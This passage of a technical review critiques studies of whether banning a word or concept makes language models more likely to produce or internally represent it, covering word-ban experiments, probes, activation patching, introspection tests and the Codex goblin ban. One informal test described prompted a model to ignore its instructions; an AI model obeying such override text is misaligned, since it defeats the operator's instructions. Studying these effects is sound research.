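The measure also can't test Wegner's prediction that the ironic effect is greatest when the load is greatest, because its average is zero at the longest filler by definition. The paper's abstract describes rebound as intensifying with longer filler, but its detailed results show rebound fading quickly. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and filler, rebound fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of filler lengths, and the other had no rebound. This pattern would occur if the effect of mentioning the word faded as the filler got longer.

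The researchers also created neutral prompts with the same topic and filler but no ban. These prompts serve as a baseline because they never mention the forbidden word. The researchers defined a second score that compares the word's probability with and without the ban at the same filler length. This score would show whether adding "do not mention sheep" makes "sheep" more likely, but they reported no values for it. They also did not include a control prompt that mentions the word without banning it, such as one with the sentence "Sheep are farm animals."

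The table shows the average rebound across all filler lengths, with negative values counted as zero.

| Model | Semantic filler (bits) | Syntactic filler (bits) | Repetition (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
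| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues report that semantic filler causes the strongest rebound. By this measure, it does so in only five of the nine models. Counting negative values as zero also lets chance fluctuations raise a model's average but not lower it below zero.

GPT-OSS-20B, which had almost no rebound, is the newest model in the group. Mann and colleagues treat it as an outlier and suggest that its training on synthetic data may be responsible. Several of the others, including GPT-2 Small and GPT-NeoX-20B, were not trained to follow instructions. They only continue a text, so they wouldn't necessarily treat "do not mention sheep" as an order. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B were trained to follow instructions and still scored above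 2 bits with semantic filler.

To find which parts of a model produce rebound, the researchers also switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and recorded how the banned word's probability changed. About 27% of the heads raised the probability, 30% lowered it and the rest made little difference. Only 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that lowered the probability most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. The strongest heads changed the word's odds about 55-fold.

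Some attention heads raise the probability of the banned word and others lower it, but these results don't show that the ban causes the increase. A head that copies recent words would raise the probability of "sheep" after any sentence about sheep. To link such a head to an ironic effect, researchers would have to show that it raises the word's probability more after a ban than after a neutral mention.

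Mann and colleagues also found that rebound lasted longer in models that distinguished more sharply between neutral and negative statements about the target (a correlation of 0.44). If they calculated this across the nine models, a correlation this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

### How strongly the question calls for the word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how likely a model was to give a word, then banned the word. The only model tested was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. Rana wrote or collected 2,500 questions and unfinished sentences, each with one obvious one-word answer. They included idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, everyday knowledge and surreal sentences about things like a "dungeon compiler".

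The baseline prompt was an instruction to answer with one word, followed by the question. The other prompt added a ban, such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' in your answer." Rana drew 16 answers to each question under the ban, 40,000 in total.

Semantic pressure is the probability that the model would give the target word if there were no ban. A model can write the same word in several ways, so Rana adds up their probabilities:

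P₀ = Σₛ Πᵢ P(sᵢ | c, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

Here s stands for each way of writing the word, such as "Paris", "paris" or "PARIS", and c is the prompt without the ban. The product multiplies the probabilities of the word's tokens. P₁ is the same sum with the ban in the prompt, so P₀ − P₁ is how much the ban lowers the word's probability.

In the corrected version of the paper, Rana fitted this curve to the share of answers that broke the ban:

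p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For a word with a semantic pressure of 0.9, the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, and p is 1 / (1 + e^0.466), or about 0.39. The ban therefore cuts the word's use from about 90% to about 39%.

| Use of the word without a ban (P₀) | Use of the word with a ban, from the curve |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 39% |

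The ban clearly works for most of this range, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Negative Constraints Backfire*. Only the first row would count as backfiring as the term is used here. But a ban that fails 39% of the time is unreliable, and the word's remaining influence is large.

The strong leftover influence may also reflect the difficulty of a task in which the banned word is the only correct answer. A person avoiding a white bear can think of anything else, and a designer told not to use a straw can draw a spout. A model asked for the capital of France in one word, but forbidden to say "Paris", must break the ban, give a wrong answer or refuse to answer. Rana had another model, GPT-5.2, check that every question had a single best answer, so most of the experiment involves this conflict. A model that answers "Paris" may be putting accuracy ahead of the ban.

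### When the word was unlikely anyway

The curve suggests that a ban raises the use of words with a semantic pressure below about 6%, but this apparent rise could come from the formula. A logistic curve can't reach zero, so it gives σ(−2.95), or 5%, even for a word that would never have appeared without the ban. Testing for a real rise requires looking directly at the results for low-pressure prompts.

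In the corrected version, the model obeyed the ban on 942 low-pressure prompts and broke it on 62. With the ban, the word's probability fell by an average of 0.02 on the prompts where the model obeyed and rose by an average of 0.41 on those where it didn't. These 62 prompts are the paper's closest parallel to the white bear effect, because the model gave a word it probably would not have given if the prompt hadn't named it.

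The average change over all the low-pressure prompts is much smaller:

(62 × 0.41 − 942 × 0.02) / 1,004 ≈ 0.007

That is a rise of less than one percentage point, and it would have disappeared if about 15 of the 62 failures had been successes with typical results. The ban made little difference to most prompts but a large difference to a few. Someone who needs to keep a word out of every answer might reasonably worry about those few, despite the small average.

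The figure of 0.41 can exaggerate the danger because it comes only from prompts on which the model said the forbidden word. When a word starts out unlikely, those prompts will mostly be ones on which its probability rose.

Rana's baseline prompt never names the word, so the rise on those 62 prompts could come entirely from the mention, and the ban could even have reduced it. Testing a sentence that mentions the word without banning it, such as "The word 'Paris' has five letters", would help separate the effect of the mention from that of the ban. For the same reason, the fall from 90% to 39% may understate how well the prohibition works once the word is in the prompt.

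With this model, if the rest of the prompt doesn't name the word, a ban would be well worth adding when the word is likely to come up, but would help very little on average when the word is unlikely to.

### The revised explanation of failures

In the first version of the paper, Rana attributed 87.5% of failures to priming, in which naming the word activates it and the ban then fails to suppress it. Rana therefore advised people not to name the word they want to avoid and suggested alternatives such as "Do not mention any cities", but tested none of them.

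The 87.5% figure covers 441 of 504 failures. In each, the ban had raised the word's probability, or the model, just before answering, gave more attention to the banned word in the instruction than to the words "do not".

The attention criterion can identify a cause of failure only if successes meet it less often than failures do. The first version's averages suggested that they didn't. Among high-pressure prompts that ended in failure, the banned word received on average 20.5% of the attention within the instruction, and "do not" received 14.1%. Among those that ended in success, the figures were 20.0% and 14.2%, so the average success also met the criterion.

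In the corrected version, Rana found that this attention pattern is as common in successes as in failures. The probability criterion is more informative, since the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. An increase in probability could therefore explain at most about a quarter of failures. In most failures, the word was already likely and the ban didn't lower its probability enough.

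The correction changed the fitted curve less than it changed the explanation. At a semantic pressure of 0.9, the first version's curve, σ(−2.40 + 2.27 P₀), gives 41% and the corrected version's gives 39%. At zero pressure, they give 8% and 5%.

An example in the first version suggests a problem with the measure of pressure. A ban on "Real", the currency of Brazil, reportedly lowered the word's probability by 0.92, to 0.82. Its probability before the ban would therefore have been 1.74, but no probability can exceed 1. The cause may be double counting. The list of written forms includes both "Real" and "Real.", but any answer that begins with "Real." also begins with "Real", so adding their probabilities counts some answers twice.

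### The late layers

Rana also used a method called the logit lens to examine where in the model the banned word gains probability. It applies the model's final step to the numbers in an earlier layer, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. In the first version's results, the banned word's probability stayed near zero through the first 21 of the model's 28 layers, then rose steeply in the last seven.

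| Average probability of the target at the last layer | Without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the model obeyed | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Prompts on which the model broke the ban | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Rana emphasized that the ban lowered the forbidden word's probability about four times as much in successes as in failures. Some such difference is bound to appear when researchers sort prompts by outcome. Suppose two words both start at a probability of 0.9, and the ban lowers one to 0.1 and the other to 0.8. The model is much more likely to say the second word, so the second prompt will probably be counted as a failure. The weak suppression describes what happened on that prompt but doesn't explain why.

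Each layer has a feed-forward network as well as attention heads, and it processes each token's numbers separately. In the last layer, this network raised the target's probability by 0.39 in failures and 0.10 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.13 and 0.05, respectively. Rana concluded that the feed-forward network can override the suppression.

That may be right, but a feed-forward network might raise the probability of the most likely answer whether or not there is a ban. Since the target's probability emerges only in the last few layers, something in those layers has to raise it whenever the model outputs the word. It would help to measure the network's contribution to the same answers without the ban. If the contribution were the same, the network would be working as usual, and the failure would lie in whatever should have counteracted it.

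Rana tested for causes with activation patching, which copies numbers a model computes in one run into another run. Rana ran the model on 769 high-pressure prompts with and without the ban, then repeated the run with the ban, replacing the numbers at one layer with those from the run without it. If this changes the word's probability, the numbers at that layer carry information that affects the answer.

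Replacing the numbers at layers 24 to 27 raised the target's probability by 0.03 to 0.07, while replacing them at earlier layers lowered it by as much as 0.22. Rana concluded that layers 23 to 27 cause violations.

The test doesn't show that the late layers defeat the ban. The numbers at a late layer contain the results of nearly all the computation before it, so transplanting them from a run without the ban largely restores the answer the model would have given in that run. If the ban had been lowering the word's probability, the transplant should raise it again, even in a model that obeyed perfectly. The result therefore shows only that the ban's effect is present in the late layers.

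The fall after early transplants is harder to interpret. Rana suggests that the early layers of the baseline run carry information that supports suppression, but it would be odd for a run without a ban to contain such information. The transplant may simply disrupt the model, because numbers from a shorter prompt don't necessarily fit into a longer one. Transplants from an equally long prompt that mentions the word neutrally would be a better test. Rana acknowledges that replacing everything at a layer can't show which component is responsible.

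### Repeating an answer that nobody named

If models failed mainly because the prompt names the forbidden word, they should rarely fail when the prompt leaves it out. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The question rules out "Madrid" without mentioning it, and any other city is a correct answer.

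The researchers asked eight models ordinary questions about facts, reasoning puzzles and, for some models, pictures. They then added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to the questions each model had answered correctly. The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, and Llama 3.1-8B had the highest rate. Of the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time.

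These failures occur without any mention of the answer, so they can't come from the kind of priming that Rana's first version described. They also aren't ironic effects, because the word "not" reduced the use of the answer from 100% to between 37% and 71%. The baseline is 100% because the researchers kept only the cases in which the model had answered "Madrid" to the ordinary question.

The task differs from an explicit ban. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may assume the user meant to ask what is. "Do not say Madrid" makes that mistake less likely. But the results partly agree with Rana's, in that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, much as they broke bans more often when semantic pressure was high.

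Yoon and colleagues traced what happens inside four open models when they do change their answer. Some attention heads that would normally retrieve "Madrid" become less active. Other heads still steer the model towards naming a city, and certain units in the feed-forward networks make a particular replacement, such as "Paris", more likely. This replacement is much the same whatever the original answer was. When it is also the forbidden answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

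The same changes occurred in failures, but more weakly. In Gemma 3-12B, one head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it didn't. Like Rana's comparison, this one sorts cases by outcome, so on its own it has the same weakness. But Yoon and colleagues also doubled the change in the feed-forward units on questions where the model had failed, and the model then repeated its answer in 59% of those cases instead of all of them. This is better evidence that suppression had been too weak, because strengthening part of the mechanism changed the outcome.

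The researchers then trained Gemma 3-12B to make larger corrections when it was more confident of the original answer. On the kind of factual question used in training, the share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97%. On five other sets of questions, it rose from 47% to 85%. The model's average score on general tests hardly fell.

### Word bans in newer models

Several 2026 tests counted how often models used forbidden words. They allowed longer answers than Rana did, so a model could usually avoid those words and still do the task.

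In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using a list of related words. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models avoided all the forbidden words in 25% to 34% of their descriptions when they weren't told which words were forbidden, and in 91% to 97% when the prompt listed them. Compliance dropped to 72% with reasoning switched off, which suggests that some models benefit from planning or checking an answer. As in Rana's experiment, the prompt both named and banned the words, but here the net effect was a large improvement in compliance.

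*Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) tested word bans on six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as they solved reasoning problems. One ban covered 20 filler words, such as "very", "really" and "just", and 79.5% to 98.3% of answers contained none of them, depending on the model. Another banned all forms of "have", which 86.4% to 99.8% of answers avoided. Claude Sonnet 4 complied most often with both bans, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, complied least often.

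A third ban covered all forms of the verb "to be", which are much harder to avoid in ordinary English. Models that broke this ban got feedback and another try. About half as many first answers passed the checks as in the group with no ban. This fits the general idea behind semantic pressure, though Jehu-Appiah didn't measure how likely each word was beforehand.

A careless count can also make bans look ineffective. The study's first program for detecting filler words flagged 2,509 violations, but 1,758 of these came from harmless phrases such as "rather than" and "just as". A ban on "rather" as a filler word doesn't obviously cover "rather than", so a model that used the phrase may still have followed the instruction.

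Banning filler words seems to have improved the models' reasoning. Their accuracy was 83.0% without the ban and 89.7% in answers that fully obeyed it. When answers that broke the ban were included, the gain was still 6 percentage points. Jehu-Appiah, who had predicted no effect, suggests that almost any restriction can push a model away from fluent but shallow answers.

Models have mostly obeyed other bans, but their answers became much less thorough. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, told seven models to answer everyday and technical questions without commas, without the word "the", or under similar restrictions. The models obeyed most of these bans more than 90% of the time. A long answer in English would almost certainly contain "the", so avoiding it this often is a large effect. But in the three models studied most closely, banning "the"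 reduced ratings of thoroughness by 19% to 42%.

Models can often write a fuller answer first and then remove the forbidden words. When the researchers let three models do this, they kept between 59% and 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when they had to obey the ban from the start. Many newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, get perfect scores on NC-Bench's *Forbidden words eliminated*, which tests removing forbidden words from a text. That task is easier than avoiding a word while writing, because the words to remove are already in the text.

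### The ban on goblins

A word ban in a commercial product attracted wide attention in April 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins frequently in their answers. OpenAI traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The mentions also spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

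GPT-5.5 still had the habit of mentioning goblins when OpenAI tested it in Codex, its coding tool, so the company added a ban to Codex's instructions to the model. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, these instructions forbade talk of goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI published no figures for how often goblins appeared in Codex before and after the ban.

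An informal test, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, compared five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 with and without the Codex instructions. Each model gave ten answers per condition to each of three questions that might bring up goblins, such as what it would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy. Goblins appeared in 18 of 150 answers without the instructions and in 4 of 150 with them. GPT-5.5, the model that prompted the ban, never mentioned goblins even without the instructions, so the test can't show whether the ban worked on it.

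The answer "goblin" was more common with the instructions than without them in only one of 15 comparisons. When asked for a creature beginning with "G", GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" in 3 of 10 runs with the instructions and in none of 10 without them. A difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in five. The question also told the model to ignore its instructions and added "you know what to write", which a model that had just read a ban on goblins could easily take as a hint.

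## Whether a forbidden idea stays active inside a language model

A model that obeys a ban on the word "knife" may still represent knives internally while it writes. Researchers have looked for these representations in the numbers a model computes for each token. Their findings depend heavily on which tokens they examine and what they compare the ban with.

### How a probe detects a concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to recognize a concept from a model's internal activity. For each of their 17 kinds of concept, they had an average of 24 sentences that expressed it, such as one about a white bear walking across a frozen landscape. They also had 24 similar sentences that left it out, such as one about a seal on a frozen shore, and 10 that came closer without expressing it, such as one about a large animal in the snow. They trained a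 separate probe for each layer of the model:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers the model computes at that layer, w holds a weight for each number, and b is a constant. The function σ, the S-shaped curve that Rana fitted to broken bans, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until examples with the concept score close to 1 and examples without it score close to 0.

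The researchers trained the probes on 65% of the examples and tested them on the rest. Probes that used the average of h over all tokens gave an example with the concept a higher score than an example without it about 92% of the time.

A probe score of 0.8 means that the model's activity resembles its activity when it reads about white bears, not that the model has an 80% chance of mentioning one. Sentences about white bears usually contain the words "white bear" or "polar bear", so a probe may mostly be detecting those words.

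### Concepts named in a ban

The researchers then applied the probes to 136 requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment", each in five versions. The first was the request alone. The others added an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention a white bear, not to mention "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers.

The table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B. Each row shows the layer where the direct ban raised the score the most compared with the version with no mention.

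| Tokens examined | No mention | Request to include | Ban | Ban on a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens associated with the target (layer 4) | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Average of all tokens (layer 1) | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Last token (layer 3) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

A banned concept was much easier to detect than one the prompt never mentioned. In this table it also scores higher than a requested concept, slightly in the first two rows and by 0.30 at the last token, but the layers were chosen because the ban had its largest effect there, which raises the banned concept's scores relative to the requested one's. From layer 8 onwards, the tokens associated with the target scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower after a ban than after a request. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore conclude that they did not find a full white bear effect.

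The gap between the ban and no mention is weak evidence of what the ban does. At layer 0, which is the model's input, the tokens associated with the target scored 0.80 after both the ban and the request, and 0.22 when the prompt didn't mention it. No layer has yet combined information from different words, so the scores can't reflect whether the instruction forbids the bear or asks for it. The gap of 0.58 must come from the words themselves. The gap was nearly the same at the last layer, at 0.59.

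Averaging over all the tokens has the same problem, because the average includes the words that name the target. The researchers also examined the last token alone, where the effect of a ban peaked within the first four layers and then faded, while after a request the concept stayed detectable through the middle and later layers. They suggest that a ban briefly makes the concept more accessible while the model reads the instruction, and that later layers then weaken the concept.

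The order of the words could also explain the early peak. In the example prompts, the ban ends by naming the white bear, so a probe at the end of the ban is right beside the name, while the request ends with "in the description". At layer 3, the request scored no higher than the prompt with no mention, even though the model was being asked to write about the bear. Since the measurement at that layer missed a concept the model was asked to use, it can't show that a ban makes a concept unusually active.

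Banning a description of the target, without naming it, still raised the scores, including in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, two other small open models. Averaged over layers, Gemma's scores were 0.13 with no mention, 0.54 with the banned description and 0.71 with the request, so the probes respond to more than the exact name. But describing a large white mammal in the Arctic brings a polar bear to mind whether or not anyone forbids it, and the study has no mention-only control because none of its five versions names or describes the target neutrally.

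### Text that drifts towards the target

A concept could be detectable without affecting what the model writes. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for an effect by measuring how similar in meaning each output was to the target.

| Version of the prompt | Average similarity to the target | Outputs that named the target | Outputs scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 0.275 | 10.0% | 408 |
| Unrelated ban | 0.299 | 12.3% | 408 |
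| Ban | 0.284 | 0% | 375 |
| Ban on a description | 0.282 | 0% | 380 |
| Request to include | 0.395 | 48.3% | 408 |

In matched comparisons, banning the target raised the text's similarity to it by 0.012 compared with not mentioning it (d = 0.23). The effect is statistically significant but a tenth as large as the effect of requesting the target. If the differences follow a bell curve, the text written under a ban would be closer to the target in about 59% of pairs.

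However, banning the target raised the text's similarity to it significantly less than banning something unrelated did (d = −0.26). The small increase may therefore come from adding any ban, perhaps because a ban changes the length or style of an answer. It isn't good evidence that the forbidden concept leaked into the text.

Missing outputs complicate both comparisons. The researchers excluded outputs that broke the ban, and 33 of the 408 are missing from the ban's row. If all 33 named the target, the model broke the ban 8% of the time, almost as often as it named the target with no ban. If those outputs were also as similar to the target as the requested ones, including them would raise the ban's average from 0.284 to 0.293. The drift would then be larger, but no larger than after an unrelated ban.

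Drift isn't necessarily a fault either. When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. Someone who asked about a mental health crisis and banned the term "self-harm" might want an answer about those topics.

### Copying a sentence without thinking of aquariums

Another kind of experiment measures a model's activity only while it writes words unrelated to the target. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked Claude models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums".

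Lindsey first found a direction in the model's activity that represents aquariums, v, by recording the model as it was about to discuss them and subtracting its average activity for other words. The measure was the cosine similarity between v and the activity h on each copied token:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

A value of 1 means h and v point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. As a baseline, Lindsey calculated the similarity to words that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

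Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but most still represented it above the baseline even when told not to think about it. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. Older and less capable models typically had a larger gap, so they weren't simply worse at following the instruction.

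The models also differed at the last layer, which determines the next word. In recent models such as Opus 4.1, activity for a word they were told to think about returned to baseline by that layer, but in the Claude 3 models it did not. Lindsey compares the pattern in the Claude 3 models to an impulse to say the word. When a model is told not to say a word, activity that fades before the last layer should matter less than activity that persists.

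The word "not" alone doesn't explain the difference between the two instructions. Lindsey also tried statements such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", along with their positive versions. The positive and negative statements differed much less than the instructions did, or not at all. These statements could also serve as mention-only controls for the ban, but Lindsey used them only to compare positive with negative wording.

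Other people have repeated the experiment on open models. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* found a smaller effect in the same direction, and *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* extended the test to the Qwen3 family.

The largest follow-up, *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 open models with 50 sentences and 10 concepts. The baseline was a prompt only to copy the sentence, with no mention of the concept. The researchers calculated each instruction's effect as its difference from this baseline, divided by how much the baseline varied between sentences.

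By this measure, telling Llama 3.1 8B to think about a concept raised the concept's activity by 14 standard deviations at the most responsive layer. Telling it not to think about the concept left the activity close to the baseline, as it did in most of the other models. A few models kept a weak trace of the forbidden concept. In Qwen 3-Coder 480B, the concept's activity averaged at least 0.35 standard deviations above the baseline at every layer measured, compared with a rise of 10.9 when the model was told to think about it.

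The trace was strongest on punctuation and words such as "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens need to carry less information for the copying task, which leaves room for other information.

Part of the disagreement with Lindsey comes from the measure. Kowalski and colleagues multiplied the cosine by the overall size of the activity:

projection = |h| × cos(h, v)

In later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine stayed above the baseline after a ban, as it did in Lindsey's experiment, so the forbidden concept made up a larger share of the activity. But the overall size of the activity fell, which brought the projection back close to the baseline. The Gemma experiment doesn't show which of the two measures better predicts whether a model will say the word.

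A model that can follow "do not think about bread" may still lack general control over its activity. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) showed ten models a score based on their activity and asked them to raise or lower it while the sentence stayed fixed. Only three models succeeded, and only slightly.

### A ban compared with a neutral mention

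The missing control appears in a 2026 study from Anthropic by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They developed the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's current activity makes it more likely to say, either immediately or later:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J records how a small change at one layer affects activity at the end of the model, for the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. The norm step rescales the result, W converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens that Rana used leaves out J, so it works less well in earlier layers. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, the reviewer found the study's main evidence compelling and expected its lens to be a useful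 but limited tool in practice.

Gurnee and colleagues had three Claude models copy a sentence about a painting under several kinds of instruction, each with five to eight wordings. They counted how often the target ranked first in the lens's ranking at any layer and on any copied token. With no instruction, the target almost never ranked first. When the prompt merely mentioned the target, it ranked first on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it raised the rate only slightly. An instruction such as "whatever you do, do not think about X" produced about the same rate as the neutral mention.

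The target appears more often after a ban than with no instruction, which Gurnee and colleagues call a white bear effect. But simply mentioning the target accounts for nearly all of the increase. Compared with a neutral mention, the ban neither backfired nor helped much.

Their count may miss a benefit of bans, because a target that came first on only one token counted as much as a target that came first throughout the sentence. A ban could therefore shorten or weaken the activity without changing the count. This may be one reason Kowalski and colleagues, who averaged over the whole sentence, found that bans worked better, though they also tested different models.

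The prompt's wording mattered more than whether it named the target. In all three models, the target came first much less often after a statement that it was irrelevant to the task than after a neutral mention. Both prompts named the target, so naming a concept doesn't always keep it active in a model.

### Is the activity a fault?

A model told not to think about aquariums breaks the instruction if it represents them internally at all, even if its output never mentions them. But an instruction not to mention knives applies only to the output, so a model can follow it fully while "knife" is strongly active in every layer except the last.

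Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may have to keep a forbidden concept active to check that it is avoiding it. This is plausible only at points where the concept might come up. A model told not to write "knife" needs some way to distinguish that word from the permitted ones after "she chopped the onions with a", but it has nothing to check when it copies a sentence about a painting. The concept doesn't have to stay active between those points, because the instruction stays in the prompt and attention can retrieve it.

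Detecting the concept inside a model doesn't show whether the model uses it. As with the brain scans of people suppressing images, the information may be present without having any effect. A better test is to remove the concept from the model's activity and see whether the model becomes better or worse at avoiding it.

Gurnee and colleagues used sentences that implied an answer without naming it. One described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a country the sentence did not describe. For 63 such items on which the model did both tasks well, they removed the direction for the implied word, here "France", from one group of layers at a time.

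| Layers from which they removed the implied word | When asked to name it | When asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier (38% to 54% of the way through the model) | Almost no change | The model said it about five times as often |
| Later (75% to 92% of the way through) | The model said it less often | The model said it less often |

The earlier activity helped the model avoid "France", while the later activity pushed it to say "France". Activity for the same concept can therefore have opposite effects depending on where in the model it occurs, and a total for the whole model or a score averaged over layers would mix these effects.

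The researchers chose items on which the model already did well, so almost any disturbance might have made it look worse. To check this, they removed an equal amount of another word from the same category, such as another country, and found a significantly smaller effect. The fivefold increase also started from a low rate, since the model had at most a 15% chance of giving the forbidden answer on any chosen item.

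The result supports only half of the comparison with Wegner's monitor. His monitor has to represent the forbidden thought to detect it, and the model likewise seems to need to represent "France" to avoid saying it. But Wegner also held that monitoring makes the thought more accessible. If the earlier activity had mainly had that effect, removing it should have made the model say "France" less often. However, the model had no second task, and Wegner expected the harm mainly under mental load.

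Another result from the same study looks more like the monitor in ironic process theory. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence after being told not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, words beginning with "fail" ranked among the lens's top five on 93% of trials, and "damn" did so on 82%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about it. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures for the instruction not to think about something were 17% and 30%.

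Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model detecting its own failure to suppress the thought. But the forbidden concept appeared on nearly every trial, so there were too few successes to compare with the failures. The instruction alone may activate the idea of failure, since people who write about trying not to think of something usually say that they couldn't.

The experiment with France also doesn't establish what happens after an ordinary ban. Its prompts never named the forbidden answer, so the model had to work out what to avoid. A prompt that says "do not mention knives" includes the word, so the model might be able to look it up there without the earlier activity.

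Researchers could test this with the same intervention by asking a model to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives, and removing the direction for "knife" from different layers as it writes. If the model then used the word more often, the activity was helping it comply. If it still avoided the word but mentioned cutting boards and chopping less often, the activity was causing drift. If nothing changed, the activity the probe found had no detectable effect on the text. Repeating the test after a neutral mention of knives would show whether any effect was specific to the ban, and removing the direction for an unrelated word would show whether the intervention had just disrupted the model.

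## Language models in open-ended tasks, and alternatives to a ban

People often want more open-ended work from a language model than a one-word answer. A programmer may want a program that avoids an existing program's method, and a company may want product ideas unlike those it already has. To match the experiments on designers most closely, researchers would show a model an example, forbid the example's features and count how many of them appear in the new work. They have come nearest to this with computer programs, because software can check whether a program works.

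### Programs that must avoid an earlier solution

*Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure called denial prompting. GPT-4 solved a programming problem and listed the techniques in its solution, such as loops or recursion. It then had to solve the problem again without one of those techniques, chosen at random. Each further round added another ban, up to five. GPT-4's earlier solutions stayed in the conversation, so its position was much like that of a designer who has seen the sample cup and been told not to use a straw.

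But the researchers used this stage only to prepare a test. They gave eight models the problems and the lists of bans, but not the earlier solutions. The models therefore saw the technique named only in the ban, as when a client says, unprompted, that a cup must not have a straw. The table shows GPT-4's results on the 199 problems, only 97 of which had five bans.

| Bans | Programs with no banned technique | Compliance per ban that this implies | Programs that passed the tests |
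|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 16.1% |
| 1 | 75.4% | 75% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 68% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 69% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 71% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 68% | 2.1% |

The fall from 75.4% to 14.4% mostly reflects the number of bans, since a program written under five bans has five chances to break one. The third column shows how often GPT-4 would have to obey each ban to produce these results, if it obeyed them independently and at the same rate. That rate falls only from 75% to about 70%, so GPT-4 followed each ban nearly as well in a long list as in a short one.

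These figures can't show how much the bans helped, because the table doesn't include how often GPT-4 would have used the same techniques without them. Each banned technique came from one of GPT-4's own solutions, so it would probably have used many of them again. The bans did make the programs more unusual. With no ban, 4.5% of the techniques GPT-4 used appeared in none of 30 human solutions. That share rose to 11.9% with one ban and 15.3% with five. However, with four or five bans, no program was both correct and free of banned techniques. Newer models program much better, so these failure rates are mainly of historical interest.

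Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, used GPT-4.1 to build 551 harder problems in a similar way. The model banned something in the current solution, such as an operator, and then tried to revise the solution to comply. The researchers kept a ban only if the model managed this within a few attempts, so the way they built the test can't show how often bans fail. Their novelty score compares a program written under the bans, u, with one written without them, v:

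novelty = [1 − cos(eᵤ, eᵥ)] + [1 − |Gᵤ ∩ Gᵥ| / |Gᵤ ∪ Gᵥ|]

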